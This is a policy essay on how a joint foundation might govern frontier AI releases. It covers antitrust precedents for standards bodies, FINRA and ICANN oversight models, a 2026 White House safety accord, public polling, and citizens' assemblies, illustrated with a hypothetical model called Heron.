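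Unlike most safety standards, a release standard also mostly protects people other than the buyer. A boiler standard protects people who buy boilers, so it can make boilers more attractive to them. But a bank that uses Heron gains little when Heron's filters stop somebody else from attacking a hospital, and an American court might not count the hospital's safety as a benefit to competition. The foundation would have a better case if certification also helped buyers, for example by identifying models that were unlikely to damage their own systems.

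### How courts have treated standards bodies

Being a non-profit does not protect a standards body from antitrust liability. In the 1970s, a small company called Hydrolevel sold a new device that cut off a boiler's fuel when the water ran low. An executive of the dominant manufacturer was vice-chairman of the committee that interpreted the boiler code of the American Society of Mechanical Engineers. The executive helped draft an enquiry to the society about such devices, and the committee's chairman drafted a reply that implied they were unsafe. The manufacturer's salespeople then used the reply to discourage customers from buying Hydrolevel's device.

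In 1982 the Supreme Court held the society liable because its volunteers had appeared to act with its authority, even though the society had gained nothing from the scheme. An AI foundation could likewise be liable if a developer's employee used its name to discredit a competitor's model. This is another reason to keep developers off the panel that decides about Heron.

The Allied Tube case of 1988 concerned makers of steel tubing for electrical wires who wanted to keep plastic tubing out of the National Electrical Code, a private standard that many states and cities adopt as law. They recruited 230 people to join the association that wrote the code, paid their expenses and told them how to vote at its annual meeting. The proposal to allow plastic tubing lost by 394 votes to 390.

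Allied Tube, the largest steel manufacturer involved, argued that this was lobbying, which antitrust law protects. The Supreme Court disagreed because the association was a private body whose members included companies with money at stake. It said competitors may set standards together only on the understanding that they do so in a non-partisan way. The fixed voting weights that stop developers from packing a foundation with friendly start-ups would therefore help the foundation legally as well as politically.

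Congress gave standards bodies some protection in the Standards Development Organization Advancement Act of 2004. Courts must judge their standard-setting under the rule of reason. A body that notifies the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) of its work in time is liable for only actual damages rather than triple damages. To qualify, a body needs open procedures, balanced interests, an appeals process and consensus, much as ANSI requires.

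The act does not protect the companies that take part. If an unlawful delay cost ten million subscribers $2 a month each for six months, their losses would total $120 million. The foundation could owe that amount, four times its annual budget of $30 million, while the developers could owe $360 million. The act also covers only "voluntary consensus standards", and it is unclear whether that includes a standard developers have signed a contract to obey.

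### Agreeing on a test or on a date

The legal risk depends heavily on what the developers agree to. Suppose Larkfield's model, Heron, is ready in March and its closest competitor in June. If both companies agree that every model must pass a test, Larkfield can still launch three months earlier. If they agree that neither will launch before June, Larkfield's customers must wait three more months for a better model, however safe it is, and the competitor gets time to catch up.

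The table gives rough judgements for four possible agreements. No court appears to have ruled on an AI release standard.

| Agreement | Effect on competition | Likely risk under American law |
|---|---|---|
| Every model must stop 99% of a fixed set of attack requests | Companies can compete to pass sooner or score higher | Low, if the test is relevant and open to everyone |
| Every model spends up to six weeks in review | Launches come later but mostly in the same order | Moderate; the foundation would have to show that it needs the time |
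| Developers tell each other their launch dates so that they can share evaluators | Rivals can adjust their plans | High; the foundation's staff should schedule reviews in confidence |
| Nobody releases a model stronger than Heron this year | Customers lose a year of improvement | Very high |

A test can also be a hidden way to set a release date. If developers know that only two of them can stop 99.9% of attacks before autumn, a pass mark of 99.9% keeps the others out until then. The foundation would need a record of why it chose that number, preferably written by people who work for neither developer. The industry-wide slowdown that Hassabis's standards body might coordinate belongs in the last row of the table and would probably need an act of Congress.

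### The subscribers' lawsuit and the request for a waiver

On 18 September 2026, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued in a federal court in northern California over an alleged agreement of this riskiest kind. *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026) reports their claim that the four companies agreed to slow AI development, which would make the subscriptions less valuable. The plaintiffs want to represent every paying subscriber in the United States.

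Most of the plaintiffs' evidence dates from 12 September, when Amodei published an essay calling for a coordinated slowdown and Altman, Hassabis and Elon Musk publicly agreed with it. This evidence seems weak, because since 2007 the Supreme Court has required plaintiffs to allege facts that suggest an agreement, not just similar behaviour. Future plaintiffs could meet that requirement more easily if the companies set up a foundation, because its charter would be a written agreement. The case would then depend on whether the terms were reasonable.

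The subscribers accept that each company may slow down on its own, and that companies may ask the government for regulation or an antitrust exemption. They object to companies that "substitute collective restraint for individual accountability". But competition makes individual restraint difficult. Their lawyer's stronger argument is that private deals between profit-making companies are a dangerous way to control AI. A foundation in which civil society groups could block such deals would partly answer that objection.

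Amodei anticipated the legal problem and proposed in the essay that the government "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations", without necessarily taking part in them. Altman replied that OpenAI did not think it had to wait for an exemption or new legislation before starting work. They may both be right, because developers can probably share test methods under existing law but would take a serious risk by discussing when to release their models.

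Few people in Washington supported an antitrust exemption for AI companies. Senator Josh Hawley said there was "no world" in which he would agree to one for such powerful companies. FTC Chair Andrew Ferguson doubted the sincerity of companies that asked for regulation and an exemption at the same time (Law360, *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*). By October, the Trump administration was calling the request "moat-digging", meaning an attempt to keep competitors out (Law360, *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*). Hanley and Rao (2026) called the request a ruse in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*.

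Earlier in the year, senators had secured a narrow antitrust exemption for AI companies in the annual defence bill, according to Gold's *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (2026), but Amodei was still asking for a waiver in September.

In November, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) published anonymous replies from antitrust experts on whether developers need special protection to coordinate the release of new capabilities. Most of the experts opposed an exemption but would welcome guidance from the agencies. One, whose reply was the most encouraging for a joint foundation, suggested that a standard-setting organisation might address safety concerns under existing law. Another warned of a "long history" of industries that used safety as cover for anticompetitive standards. A third cited the engineers' case and argued that agencies have neither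 the authority nor the expertise to weigh lost competition against safety.

The Chamber is a business lobby that chose its own panel, so the replies are more useful for their arguments than as a survey of the profession. In *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, Miller agrees with the majority that companies already have more room for joint safety work than the argument over a waiver suggests.

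Several experts recommended a business review letter, in which the Justice Department tells a company or association whether it currently intends to challenge a plan. A foundation could submit its charter and first standard before anyone signed them. The letter would not bind private plaintiffs, so subscribers could still sue, though the department's approval would probably help the defence. General guidance is scarce. The Justice Department and the FTC withdrew their guidelines on collaboration between competitors in 2024, and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026) reported in July that the agencies were still working on an update.

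### The European rule

European Union law treats standards somewhat more predictably. Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union prohibits agreements that restrict competition. Under the European Commission's 2023 guidelines, a standard-setting agreement normally stays outside this prohibition if it meets four conditions:

- anyone affected can take part in setting the standard
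- the procedure is transparent
- nobody is obliged to comply with the standard
- anyone can use the standard on fair, reasonable and non-discriminatory terms

A joint foundation could meet all of these conditions except the third, which it would fail because its members would promise not to release a model before clearance. Failing one condition does not make an agreement illegal, but the members would have to examine its actual effects on competition. If the agreement restricted competition, they would have to show that it brought real benefits, gave consumers a fair share of them, restricted competition no more than necessary and left enough competition in the market.

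Under the guidelines, benefits to society as a whole can count in favor of an agreement on environmental or similar goals if the product's buyers share in them. That might make a filter that protects hospitals easier to defend in Europe than in the United States, since people who pay for Heron also use hospitals.

In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW a total of €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to clean diesel exhaust better than the law required. The three companies had held regular technical meetings on exhaust cleaning, and Daimler escaped a fine by reporting the scheme. AI developers would run a similar risk if they treated a 99% pass mark as a maximum and agreed not to advertise or build anything better.

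### How FINRA gets its power

FINRA avoids many of these difficulties because Congress established its role by law. The Securities Exchange Act requires most brokers to join a registered securities association, and FINRA is in practice the only one. A broker that FINRA expels loses its whole business, which is a far larger penalty than a voluntary foundation could impose.

In exchange, the SEC controls how FINRA uses this power. FINRA must submit its rule changes to the SEC, which publishes them for comment and can reject most of them. The SEC can also change FINRA's rules on its own initiative. A broker that FINRA punishes can appeal within FINRA, then to the SEC and finally to a federal court. According to Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026), the SEC "essentially farms out oversight" to FINRA.

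Government supervision can also protect against antitrust claims. In 1963 the Supreme Court ruled against the New York Stock Exchange for ordering its members to cut their direct telephone lines to a Dallas securities dealer without giving reasons or a hearing. The SEC had no power to review that decision. In 1975 the court let the exchange fix its members' commissions, which would normally be plainly illegal, because the SEC supervised those rates. A private AI foundation would be in the same position as the exchange in 1963, so it should give Larkfield a hearing and written reasons before refusing to clear Heron.

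The Constitution limits how much public power Congress can give to a private body. In 1936 the Supreme Court struck down a law that let the larger coal producers set wages and hours for the others. Four years later it upheld a coal scheme in which private boards proposed prices and a government commission approved them. Courts have mostly followed this distinction since, so a private body may help regulate an industry if a government agency has the final say.

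Alpine Securities, a broker in Utah, used this principle against FINRA. In 2023 FINRA began a fast-track case to expel Alpine, which it accused of ignoring an earlier order. The expulsion would have taken effect before the SEC could review it. In November 2024 a federal appeals court in Washington ruled 2–1 that FINRA could not expel Alpine until the SEC had reviewed the decision or the time for seeking review had run out. It reasoned that Alpine would otherwise probably be out of business by the time the SEC heard its appeal.

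The ruling was preliminary and did not accept Alpine's broader challenge to FINRA's structure. In June 2025, the Supreme Court declined to hear the case, which left the ruling in place and sent the rest of the dispute back to the lower court.

The Horseracing Integrity and Safety Authority, a newer body, may be a closer precedent for AI. In 2020 Congress gave this private non-profit power to write and enforce national racing rules under the FTC's oversight. An appeals court objected that the FTC could not change the authority's rules, so Congress gave the FTC that power. The appeals courts then disagreed about whether the FTC had enough control over enforcement, and in June 2025 the Supreme Court told them to reconsider the question. A law creating an AI body would be legally safer if, from the start, it let the supervising agency rewrite the body's rules and stop its penalties.

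None of this restricts a foundation that companies join by choice, because such a foundation uses no public power, but it would matter if Congress made clearance compulsory. Suppose the panel then ordered Larkfield to withdraw Heron, which earns $100 million a week. If the order took effect at once and the agency needed eight weeks to review it, Larkfield would lose $800 million before any official had looked at the case, and could make much the same argument as Alpine. If the order had to wait for the review, a dangerous model would stay on sale for eight weeks. A law could avoid both outcomes by requiring the agency to confirm or cancel an emergency order within three days, which would limit Larkfield's loss before the decision to about $43 million.

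### The White House Accord

The federal government has so far encouraged developers to cooperate without giving them legal protection. The accord that six companies signed at the White House on 29 September 2026 is two pages long. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, lists its four layers of control. Each company should:

- monitor its models' abilities and behaviour during training and deployment, including any unintended hacking
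- have an internal team check that these controls work
- hire an independent auditor or evaluator to check them too
- give an independent committee of its board the job of overseeing all this and making sure that problems get fixed

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to establish standards and best practices. This commitment is the closest the accord comes to a joint foundation, but it does not specify who else may attend or how the companies would adopt a standard. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the accord's terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The accord creates no legal requirements, although it leaves open the possibility that lawmakers will eventually turn its measures into law.

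Developers would be mistaken to treat the president's signature as permission to restrain competition. In the 1930s, American oil companies bought up surplus petrol to support its price and later argued that federal officials had known and approved. The Supreme Court ruled in 1940 that this approval gave them no immunity, because they had not used the procedure Congress had set for obtaining it. Regular meetings to compare safety tests are probably lawful under the accord, but the lawyers present should end a meeting if the discussion turns to launch dates.

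The accord had no deadlines until 3 December, when the White House published some. By 31 December each company should have an internal monitoring team, an external auditor and a timetable for technical safety controls. Minimum internal standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027. By the same date the companies "aim" to convene an independent board committee to review compliance. Stan points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. The standards are also internal, so six companies could adopt six different minimums, and an auditor could approve all of them.

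A White House task force, the Super Intelligence Force, oversees this work. According to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026), it adopted its charter on 15 October, which began a 120-day period for deciding how the government should handle AI. That period ends on 12 February 2027. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs the task force and helps run its working group on the accord. Ferguson, the FTC chair who doubted the companies' motives, is a vice-chair. The task force has commissioned a report on AI risks and is building a system for developers to report incidents, but it did not discuss new laws or rules at its first official meeting.

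Daws (2026) writes in *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* that Clayton might also let industry leaders set up a self-regulatory organisation for safety and security standards. Without a statute, that organisation could not require companies to join, and Clayton's permission would give it no more protection from antitrust suits than the officials' approval gave the oil companies. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, Londono (2026) welcomes the accord as a step towards self-regulation but thinks it leaves other questions about governing frontier AI unanswered.

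### Who should have the last word

In *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right*, Gadinis (2026), a law professor at Berkeley, argues for a private standards board that no politician controls. Gadinis argues that every federal agency except the Federal Reserve has answered to the White House since the Supreme Court decided *Trump v. Slaughter* in June 2026. A president could dismiss an AI regulator who blocked a friend's model or cleared a critic's.

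Gadinis also thinks developers have already built most of what is needed. Microsoft's internal review of sensitive uses has handled more than 1,900 cases since 2019, and the company once refused to put real-time facial recognition on police body cameras. Companies cannot by themselves supply a common written standard or outside auditors to check that they follow it.

Gadinis offers accounting as a precedent. The profession set up an international standards committee in 1973 and ran it as a club for 25 years. The SEC then refused to recognise the committee's rules unless it changed. Since 2001 its board members have worked full-time, without ties to their old firms, and have been paid by a foundation they do not control. In 2009 securities regulators gained a veto over who sits on the board, but over nothing else. More than 140 jurisdictions now require its standards.

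The accounting example is a good model for a board's independence, but it depends on governments more than Gadinis's argument suggests. The accountants reformed their organization because a regulator demanded it, and companies follow the accounting standards because securities laws require it. A private board would also not have helped Anthropic in June 2026, when the government froze its models with an export-control order.

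Hassabis's plan keeps the private body but puts it under federal supervision. Its main legal advantage is that a supervising agency could make membership compulsory and provide both protection from antitrust claims and the government review that the Alpine ruling calls for. The body would also develop its tests with government agencies and national laboratories.

The Treasury worked on a similar plan before the White House's executive order stalled. Claims Journal reported that the new body would answer to the SEC, while Gadinis wrote that it would answer to a Treasury official. Neither is an obvious choice to judge whether a model can help build a biological weapon. If Gadinis is right about *Slaughter*, the president would also control whichever one supervised the body.

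The agency Amodei prefers could block releases from its first day. The argument for this power is strongest where a mistake is irreversible. Hassabis's body would begin with voluntary reviews, so a developer could publish a dangerous model's weights before reviews became compulsory. An agency would not need developers' consent, so it could regulate companies that refuse to join a foundation. It would also raise no antitrust problem, because the government would make the decision. But it would need a law from Congress, and it would be the option most exposed to political pressure.

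The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, argues that Trump already runs what amounts to a licensing system, without authority from Congress and in near-total secrecy. If so, a statute with published criteria and a right of appeal could leave the president with less arbitrary power over releases than he has now.

Altman wants a forum led by the United States and patterned on the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites. Axios reports that the forum would certify countries as well as companies, and would use access to frontier models and markets to make them comply. His proposal deals most directly with the spread of models across borders, since an American agency could do little about weights published in China.

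But the offer of access is worth less to countries that already have strong models. In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot unveiled Kimi K3, which rivalled more expensive American systems. Nuclear inspectors also have an easier job than AI inspectors would, because enriched uranium is hard to make and cannot be copied the way a model can.

Graham Steele, a former Treasury official, wrote for the Roosevelt Institute in September 2026 that self-regulation should only narrowly supplement public rules. On this view, lawmakers should decide which risks are unacceptable and who can stop a release, and a private body might fill in technical details such as how to run a hacking test. The history of FINRA's predecessor, which neglected its duties for years until the SEC stepped in, supports this view.

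In *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026), Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, said outside testers cannot change companies' behaviour without other tools, including a duty for companies to fix the faults testers find. Congress has not passed such rules, so for now there is little for self-regulation to supplement.

Much of this disagreement is about facts. Gadinis expects political control to distort decisions more than company influence does, while Steele's position makes sense if company influence distorts them more. There is evidence for both fears. Brokers weakened their own regulator in the 1990s, and Anthropic and OpenAI both complained that the government's restrictions in June 2026 were excessive for the safety problems officials had found. Hassabis's plan assumes that a government agency could not hire enough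 good evaluators, which higher salaries might change. Altman's plan depends on how long American models stay far enough ahead for other countries to want access.

The most important of these facts is whether developers will obey a voluntary standard. If they will, a private foundation could start work without waiting for Congress. Otherwise, Amodei and Steele are right to want public powers first. The six companies have promised to hire auditors, and how they respond to the auditors' findings should provide some early evidence. If an auditor finds a fault before a profitable launch, delaying the launch would strengthen the case for a voluntary body, while replacing the auditor would strengthen the case for a law.

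## Legitimacy and accountability to the public

If developers obeyed a foundation, its decisions would also affect many people who never agreed to them. A panel that clears Heron for only 200 security teams keeps it from every school, hospital and small business that would have bought access. If the panel clears Heron too readily and attackers use it to harm people, most of the victims will have had no dealings with Larkfield. Nobody elected the panel, so its authority to decide for these people needs some other basis.

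### Where a right to decide could come from

Buchanan and Keohane, in *The Legitimacy of Global Governance Institutions*, distinguish two senses of "legitimacy". An institution is legitimate in the sociological sense when people widely believe that it has the right to rule, and in the normative sense when it really has that right. Ruling includes making rules and penalizing those who break them or rewarding those who follow them, so a foundation would be ruling if it withheld a valuable certificate from companies that didn't meet its standards, even if it had no legal power. A foundation could be legitimate in one sense but not the other, since the public might trust one that companies secretly controlled or ignore one that deserved trust.

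The German political scientist Fritz Scharpf distinguished two sources of legitimacy. Rules have input legitimacy when the people who live under them have had a say in them, and output legitimacy when they solve problems that people need solved. A central bank relies mostly on output legitimacy, because voters do not set interest rates.

A joint foundation would have more input legitimacy than SAFA because civil society groups would vote on its standards, but consumers themselves would have no vote, even if a consumer group did. The effect of its reviews would be very hard to judge. Suppose they halved the yearly chance of a catastrophe from 10% to 5%. The probability of five years without a catastrophe would then be 77%, compared with 59% without the foundation. Five such years would therefore be weak evidence that the reviews worked, while everyone could see which models they had delayed.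 In its early years, the foundation would have to rely for its legitimacy mostly on who took part and how it reached its decisions.

Buchanan and Keohane wanted a standard for global institutions that was less demanding than full democracy but stricter than the formal consent of governments. It requires the continuing consent of democratic states, and it sets three further conditions:

- The institution must not persist in serious injustice. A foundation would probably pass.
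- It must bring benefits that no feasible alternative could provide as well. A foundation would pass as long as no public agency did the job, and might fail if Congress created a competent one.
- Its conduct must match its own rules and stated goals. A new foundation has no record to judge, but it would fail if it cleared a model that had missed the 99% pass mark because the developer paid a fifth of its dues.

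Outsiders must also be able to get the information they need to check these things, and to challenge the terms of the institution's accountability.

State consent is the hardest condition for a private body to meet. A government does not consent to a foundation merely by not banning it. The White House encouraged developers to write standards together, but Congress has not voted on the idea, and nobody has asked most other democracies. Keohane later adapted the standard to places that lack both a strong government and a genuine democratic public. That description fits the world as a whole fairly well, since no global electorate exists to vote on a model release.

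Bernstein (2011), in *Legitimacy in intergovernmental and non-state global governance*, argues that an institution's legitimacy depends on which communities have to accept its authority and on the wider norms of the time, and does not assume that it always requires democracy. Developers might accept an AI foundation because its tests were competent, rights groups because they had votes, and security agencies because it kept secrets. A reform that pleased one of these groups, such as publishing every test result, could easily lead another to withdraw its support.

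Bernstein and the political scientist Benjamin Cashore also described how private schemes such as forest certification win acceptance over time. At first, companies join because it benefits them. As more companies join, they press for easier rules, and environmental groups threaten to leave if the rules weaken. If the scheme survives this stage, its members come to see it as the proper place to settle disputes and stay even when they lose.

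By this account, a new AI foundation should expect its members to act on their interests rather than out of loyalty. It would be tested when its refusal to approve a model cost a developer $600 million and that developer had to decide whether to submit its next one. A timber scheme can lose one landowner without much damage, but a foundation with five members might not recover from losing the first developer it refused.

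### Whom civil society members represent

Civil society seats are supposed to give the public a voice, but the people a group represents often cannot dismiss its leaders. Union members usually elect their leaders, but those leaders may care little about people outside their industry. Subscribers to a consumer group may pay for its product tests without voting on its policies. A privacy charity may depend on a few large donors and have a board that appoints its own successors. The donors can close the charity by withdrawing their money, but the people whose privacy it defends have no power over it.

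Such a group may still know about harms that developers have overlooked, and its arguments may be right regardless of who elected it. But this is a stronger reason to hear the group than to give it a vote, and the same is true of the companies' engineers.

The public has no single opinion for a board member to represent. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 30% of Americans thought AI companies should stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety, while 47% wanted them to slow down. A board member who demanded a halt on the public's behalf would have represented fewer than a third of the people asked. *Contesting the public interest in AI governance* argues that because people disagree about what the public interest requires, they must be able to contest the decisions that companies make in its name.

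Letting the public elect its own representatives is difficult. The Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers (ICANN), the non-profit that coordinates internet names, tried this once, in 2000, when internet users around the world elected five of its directors online, one for each region. Only 34,035 people voted. Voters in Asia cast 17,745 votes and voters in Africa cast 130, so a vote in Africa counted for well over 100 times as much as one in Asia.

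A foundation will therefore probably have to accept organised groups as imperfect substitutes for the public. It could ask each civil society member to publish its funding, whom it consulted before an important vote and how it voted. The groups that elected the member could then recall it by a two-thirds vote, giving written reasons. This would make civil society members accountable to the groups that elected them, though still not to the public.

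### Reasons, judges and consequences

The Dutch scholar Mark Bovens defined accountability as a relationship in which one party has to explain and justify its conduct, another can question and judge that conduct, and the first may face consequences if the judgement is negative. A foundation that only published an annual report would be transparent but not accountable, because readers could not question it or impose consequences.

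Meta's Oversight Board shows what a duty to give reasons can achieve. The Board can order Meta to restore or remove individual posts, and it can recommend policy changes, to which Meta must reply publicly. *What AI Companies Can Learn from the Oversight Board* (Yoshino and Lemos, 2026), written by two Board members, reports that the Board has issued more than 200 decisions and more than 300 recommendations. By the Board's own count, Meta has adopted about 75% of the recommendations in whole or in part, though "in part" could cover very small changes.

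The Board's best-known case concerned Donald Trump, whose accounts Facebook (now Meta) suspended indefinitely after the attack on the US Capitol in January 2021. In May the Board upheld the suspension but objected that the company's rules did not provide for an indefinite one, and gave the company six months to choose a proper penalty. The company chose a two-year suspension. The Board also disclosed in its published decision that the company had refused to answer seven of the 46 questions put to it.

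The Board has less influence over larger choices. In January 2025 Meta announced that it would end fact-checking by outside organisations in the United States and loosened its rules on hateful speech. The Board complained in April that Meta had acted hastily and had not published an assessment of the effects on human rights, but could not reverse the changes. An AI foundation might similarly control each release but have no say over which models developers build.

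Yoshino and Lemos recommend that AI companies set up bodies that have irrevocable funding and control their own membership. Members should come from around the world, serve fixed, staggered terms, and be removable only for cause. Yoshino and Lemos have some stake in the Board's reputation, but they admit that it is far from perfect. Their criticism of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose appointees make up a majority of the company's board, is fair. The trust's governing agreement is not public, its trustees serve for only one year, and shareholders can override it in ways that outsiders do not fully understand.

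These safeguards protect a body's members from the company, but also from everyone else. Facebook's users cannot replace anyone on the Oversight Board, even if it decides badly for years. A foundation that followed this advice closely would have the same weakness as FINRA's self-appointing public governors.

ICANN does more to let outsiders judge it. Someone harmed by a decision that breaks ICANN's by-laws can challenge the decision before a panel of independent arbitrators. In 2012 Amazon applied to run internet addresses ending in ".amazon". Brazil and Peru objected, and ICANN's board rejected the application in 2014 on the advice of its committee of governments. Amazon challenged the rejection, and in 2017 the arbitrators ruled 2–1 that the board should have examined for itself whether good public-policy reasons supported refusal. ICANN allowed the application to proceed in 2019.

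The duty to give reasons worked here, but the arbitration alone took about 16 months. Heron earns money for only 26 weeks, so an appeal at Larkfield would be useful only if it produced a ruling within days or weeks. Appeals would also have to be open to people who thought the panel had been too lenient. Otherwise only developers would appeal, and the panel would become more afraid of refusing a model than of clearing one.

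ICANN's participants can also remove its directors. They gained this power in 2016, when the US government gave up the contract that had been its main means of controlling ICANN. Five groups share the power: the bodies that distribute internet addresses, the managers of country codes such as ".uk", the organisations concerned with other names such as ".com", individual users and governments. They can dismiss the whole board if at least four of the five groups agree.

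They do not appear to have removed any ICANN director this way. The threat may keep the board in line, or the power may be too difficult to use. The board was tested in 2019, when the owner of the organisation that runs ".org" agreed to sell it to a private equity firm for over a billion dollars. Charities that used ".org" addresses protested. ICANN's board refused its consent in April 2020, about two weeks after California's attorney general, who supervises charities registered in the state, urged it to do so. The attorney general's legal powers may have influenced the board more than the unused power to remove directors. The founders of an AI foundation should therefore choose carefully where to register it, because that will determine which official can intervene if its board goes wrong.

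The body behind international accounting standards gives governments a more regular role. In October 2008, during the financial crisis, European leaders wanted banks to be able to reclassify some assets to avoid reporting losses on them. The standard-setters changed the rule within days, without public consultation. A few months later, the foundation that appoints the standard-setters created a Monitoring Board of public authorities, including the SEC, the European Commission and Japan's financial regulator.

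The Monitoring Board can veto only the foundation's trustees, who appoint the people who write the standards. It can also ask the standard-setters to consider a problem. There is no well-known case of the Board rejecting a trustee, so the veto's effect is hard to measure. The Board's main use may be to give governments an alternative to threatening the standard-setters in a crisis.

An AI foundation could copy this arrangement by having a group of democratic governments approve its independent members. This would partly meet Buchanan and Keohane's requirement of state consent. The governments should be able to reject candidates but not dismiss members mid-term, because such dismissals would expose the panel to the political pressure that Gadinis fears.

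### What polls show about public support

Austin argues that AI governance must at least be representative, transparent and accountable, and that in 2026 it was none of these. A few executives and officials made the decisions in private meetings. Shortly before the White House Accord, Trump threatened AI companies with criminal and regulatory action if they tried to slow development. The morning after the companies signed, the FTC's chair revealed that the agency had been investigating the industry for weeks. Austin considers SAFA no more democratic than the federal government's improvisation.

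Part of Austin's evidence is that 86% of Americans support independent safety standards. The figure comes from the Quinnipiac poll published on 30 September 2026, which measured support for requiring AI companies to meet such standards even if this slowed development. Only 9% were opposed. A voluntary foundation could not impose that requirement on a company that stayed out. In June, the AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) likewise found that voters preferred mandatory standards to every alternative offered.

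Austin also cites a Wall Street Journal poll in which 63% favoured a pause in AI development and data-centre construction to put safeguards in place. This is about twice the share who chose to stop development in the Quinnipiac poll, which also offered the option of slowing it down. The public clearly wants more caution, but how much depends on the wording of the question. AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026) found that eight in ten Americans thought the government should prioritise keeping AI under human control, a goal that hardly anyone in the industry would dispute.

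Independent testing has the strongest support in the polls. Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026) surveyed 1,690 American adults and found that 89% favoured independent review of the most powerful systems before deployment. Vigers and Lall's *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security* reported an earlier Gallup survey in which 72% wanted independent experts to test AI systems, compared with 48% who wanted the government to do it and 37% who wanted each company to.

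People are less sure who should write the rules. In the Gallup survey, where respondents could choose more than one answer, 54% wanted government rules and 53% wanted companies to agree on shared ones. The support for shared company rules looks encouraging for a foundation, but trust in the companies is low. In the Quinnipiac poll, 74% had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. In the Verasight survey, 43% thought the rules companies had proposed were mainly designed to benefit the companies, and 9% thought they were mainly for protecting the public. When the government and a company disagree about safety, 49% would give the government the final say and 16% would give it to the company.

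None of these questions was about a foundation that companies and civil society run together. The answers suggest that the public would welcome its evaluators and distrust its company seats, but they do not show whether 99% is a high enough pass mark. Many people have not formed an opinion on such matters. In the Verasight survey, more than half said they did not know enough to say whether the government or Anthropic was the better judge of a model's safety. Frazier (2026), in *Citizens' Assemblies in AI Governance*, points out that polls only broadly indicate how people might judge particular proposals.

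### A citizens' assembly

Hélène Landemore, a political theorist at Yale, wants ordinary people to study the question and then decide. A citizens' assembly is a group chosen by lot to reflect the population, which hears experts, deliberates and makes recommendations. *Why picking citizens at random could be the best way to govern AI* (Landemore, Sorota and Tang, 2023) made an early case for one. Landemore and the philosopher John Tasioulas also suggested that a global assembly could replace or join an AI company's appointed board members, according to Democracy Without Borders. A joint foundation could similarly fill its four independent seats by lot.

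A global assembly takes years to organise, so Landemore, in *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance*, proposes starting with the chatbots that already reach about a billion people. They would ask users what they want AI to do and what it should never do, and AI models would turn the answers into a draft within months. People would then discuss and correct the draft online. Finally, local and national assemblies would feed into a global one that could amend or replace the draft. The final document would not be legally binding. Landemore compares it to the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which governments often violate but which gives critics a standard to hold them to.

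Landemore admits that the first stage would reach an unrepresentative part of humanity and that the models would not be neutral. The Economist compared 25 leading models with survey answers from 88 countries and found that the models' values were often more extreme than the average person's, and in some cases more secular or individualist than those of any society.

Companies have already shown that they can consult large numbers of people. In 2022 Meta brought nearly 6,500 people in 32 countries into small online discussions about harassment in virtual reality. In 2023 Anthropic trained a model on principles gathered from about 1,000 Americans, and in some areas its answers were less biased than the standard model's. But Anthropic wrote its 2026 constitution for Claude with a small internal team and a handful of outside experts. OpenAI paid ten teams in 2023 to develop ways of collecting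 public opinion, and Landemore, who advised that programme, thinks the programme fell far short of what the company could have supported.

The companies learned what people thought but could ignore it. Tech Policy Press' *Beyond the Facade* calls this kind of consultation "participation-washing". Governments do it too. France's Citizens' Convention on Climate, whose 150 members met from 2019 to 2020, made 149 proposals, which President Macron had promised to pass on "without filter". The members later rated the government's handling of the proposals 3.3 out of 10. An Irish assembly with no more formal power recommended legalising abortion, but its recommendation went to a referendum, and voters approved the change by 66% to 34% in 2018. If a foundation set up an assembly, its charter should oblige the board to vote on each recommendation and explain any refusal.

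Landemore also makes the more ambitious claim that an assembly could help developers slow down together. *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (2026), which Landemore wrote with Audrey Tang, Taiwan's cyber ambassador, compares the AI race to a stag hunt. Hunters who stay together will catch a stag, which feeds everyone for days, but any of them can leave at any time to catch a hare. Every hunter prefers the stag and leaves for a hare only after losing confidence that the others will stay.

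Suppose, using invented numbers, that each of five developers gains 10 if all of them slow down. A developer that races gets 4 whatever the others do, and one that slows down while another races gets nothing. Slowing down is then worthwhile only if there is more than a 40% chance that all four rivals will do the same. If they decide independently, a developer has to be about 80% confident that each of them will slow down. Landemore and Tang conclude that developers need coercion less than they need verification and a witness they all believe. Evaluators who are engaged by the companies and judge models by the companies' own thresholds cannot reassure a rival company, let alone a rival government. An assembly independent of companies and governments might be more convincing.

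This depends on whether the race is a stag hunt. If Larkfield could make an extra $600 million by launching while its rivals waited, and thought the danger was small, it would launch however much it trusted them. Reassurance from an assembly would not stop it, so the foundation would still need penalties.

The usual objections to assemblies are that their members lack expertise, take too long and cannot safely see secret evidence. *What an AI citizens' assembly should and should not decide*, an essay from August 2026, addresses all three by dividing up the work. An assembly is well suited to deciding how much risk a society should accept and for what purposes, and it can later judge whether institutions respected those values. It is badly suited to diagnosing a technical failure, which takes specialist knowledge and speed. In an emergency, officials would act within limits an assembly had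 already set.

For the hacking standard, an assembly might decide every two years how much extra risk of cyberattack is acceptable in exchange for wider access. Evaluators would turn that limit into a pass mark, the panel would apply it to Heron, and the next assembly would review a sample of the panel's decisions. The French convention took about nine months, and three new frontier models might appear in that time, but people's values change much more slowly.

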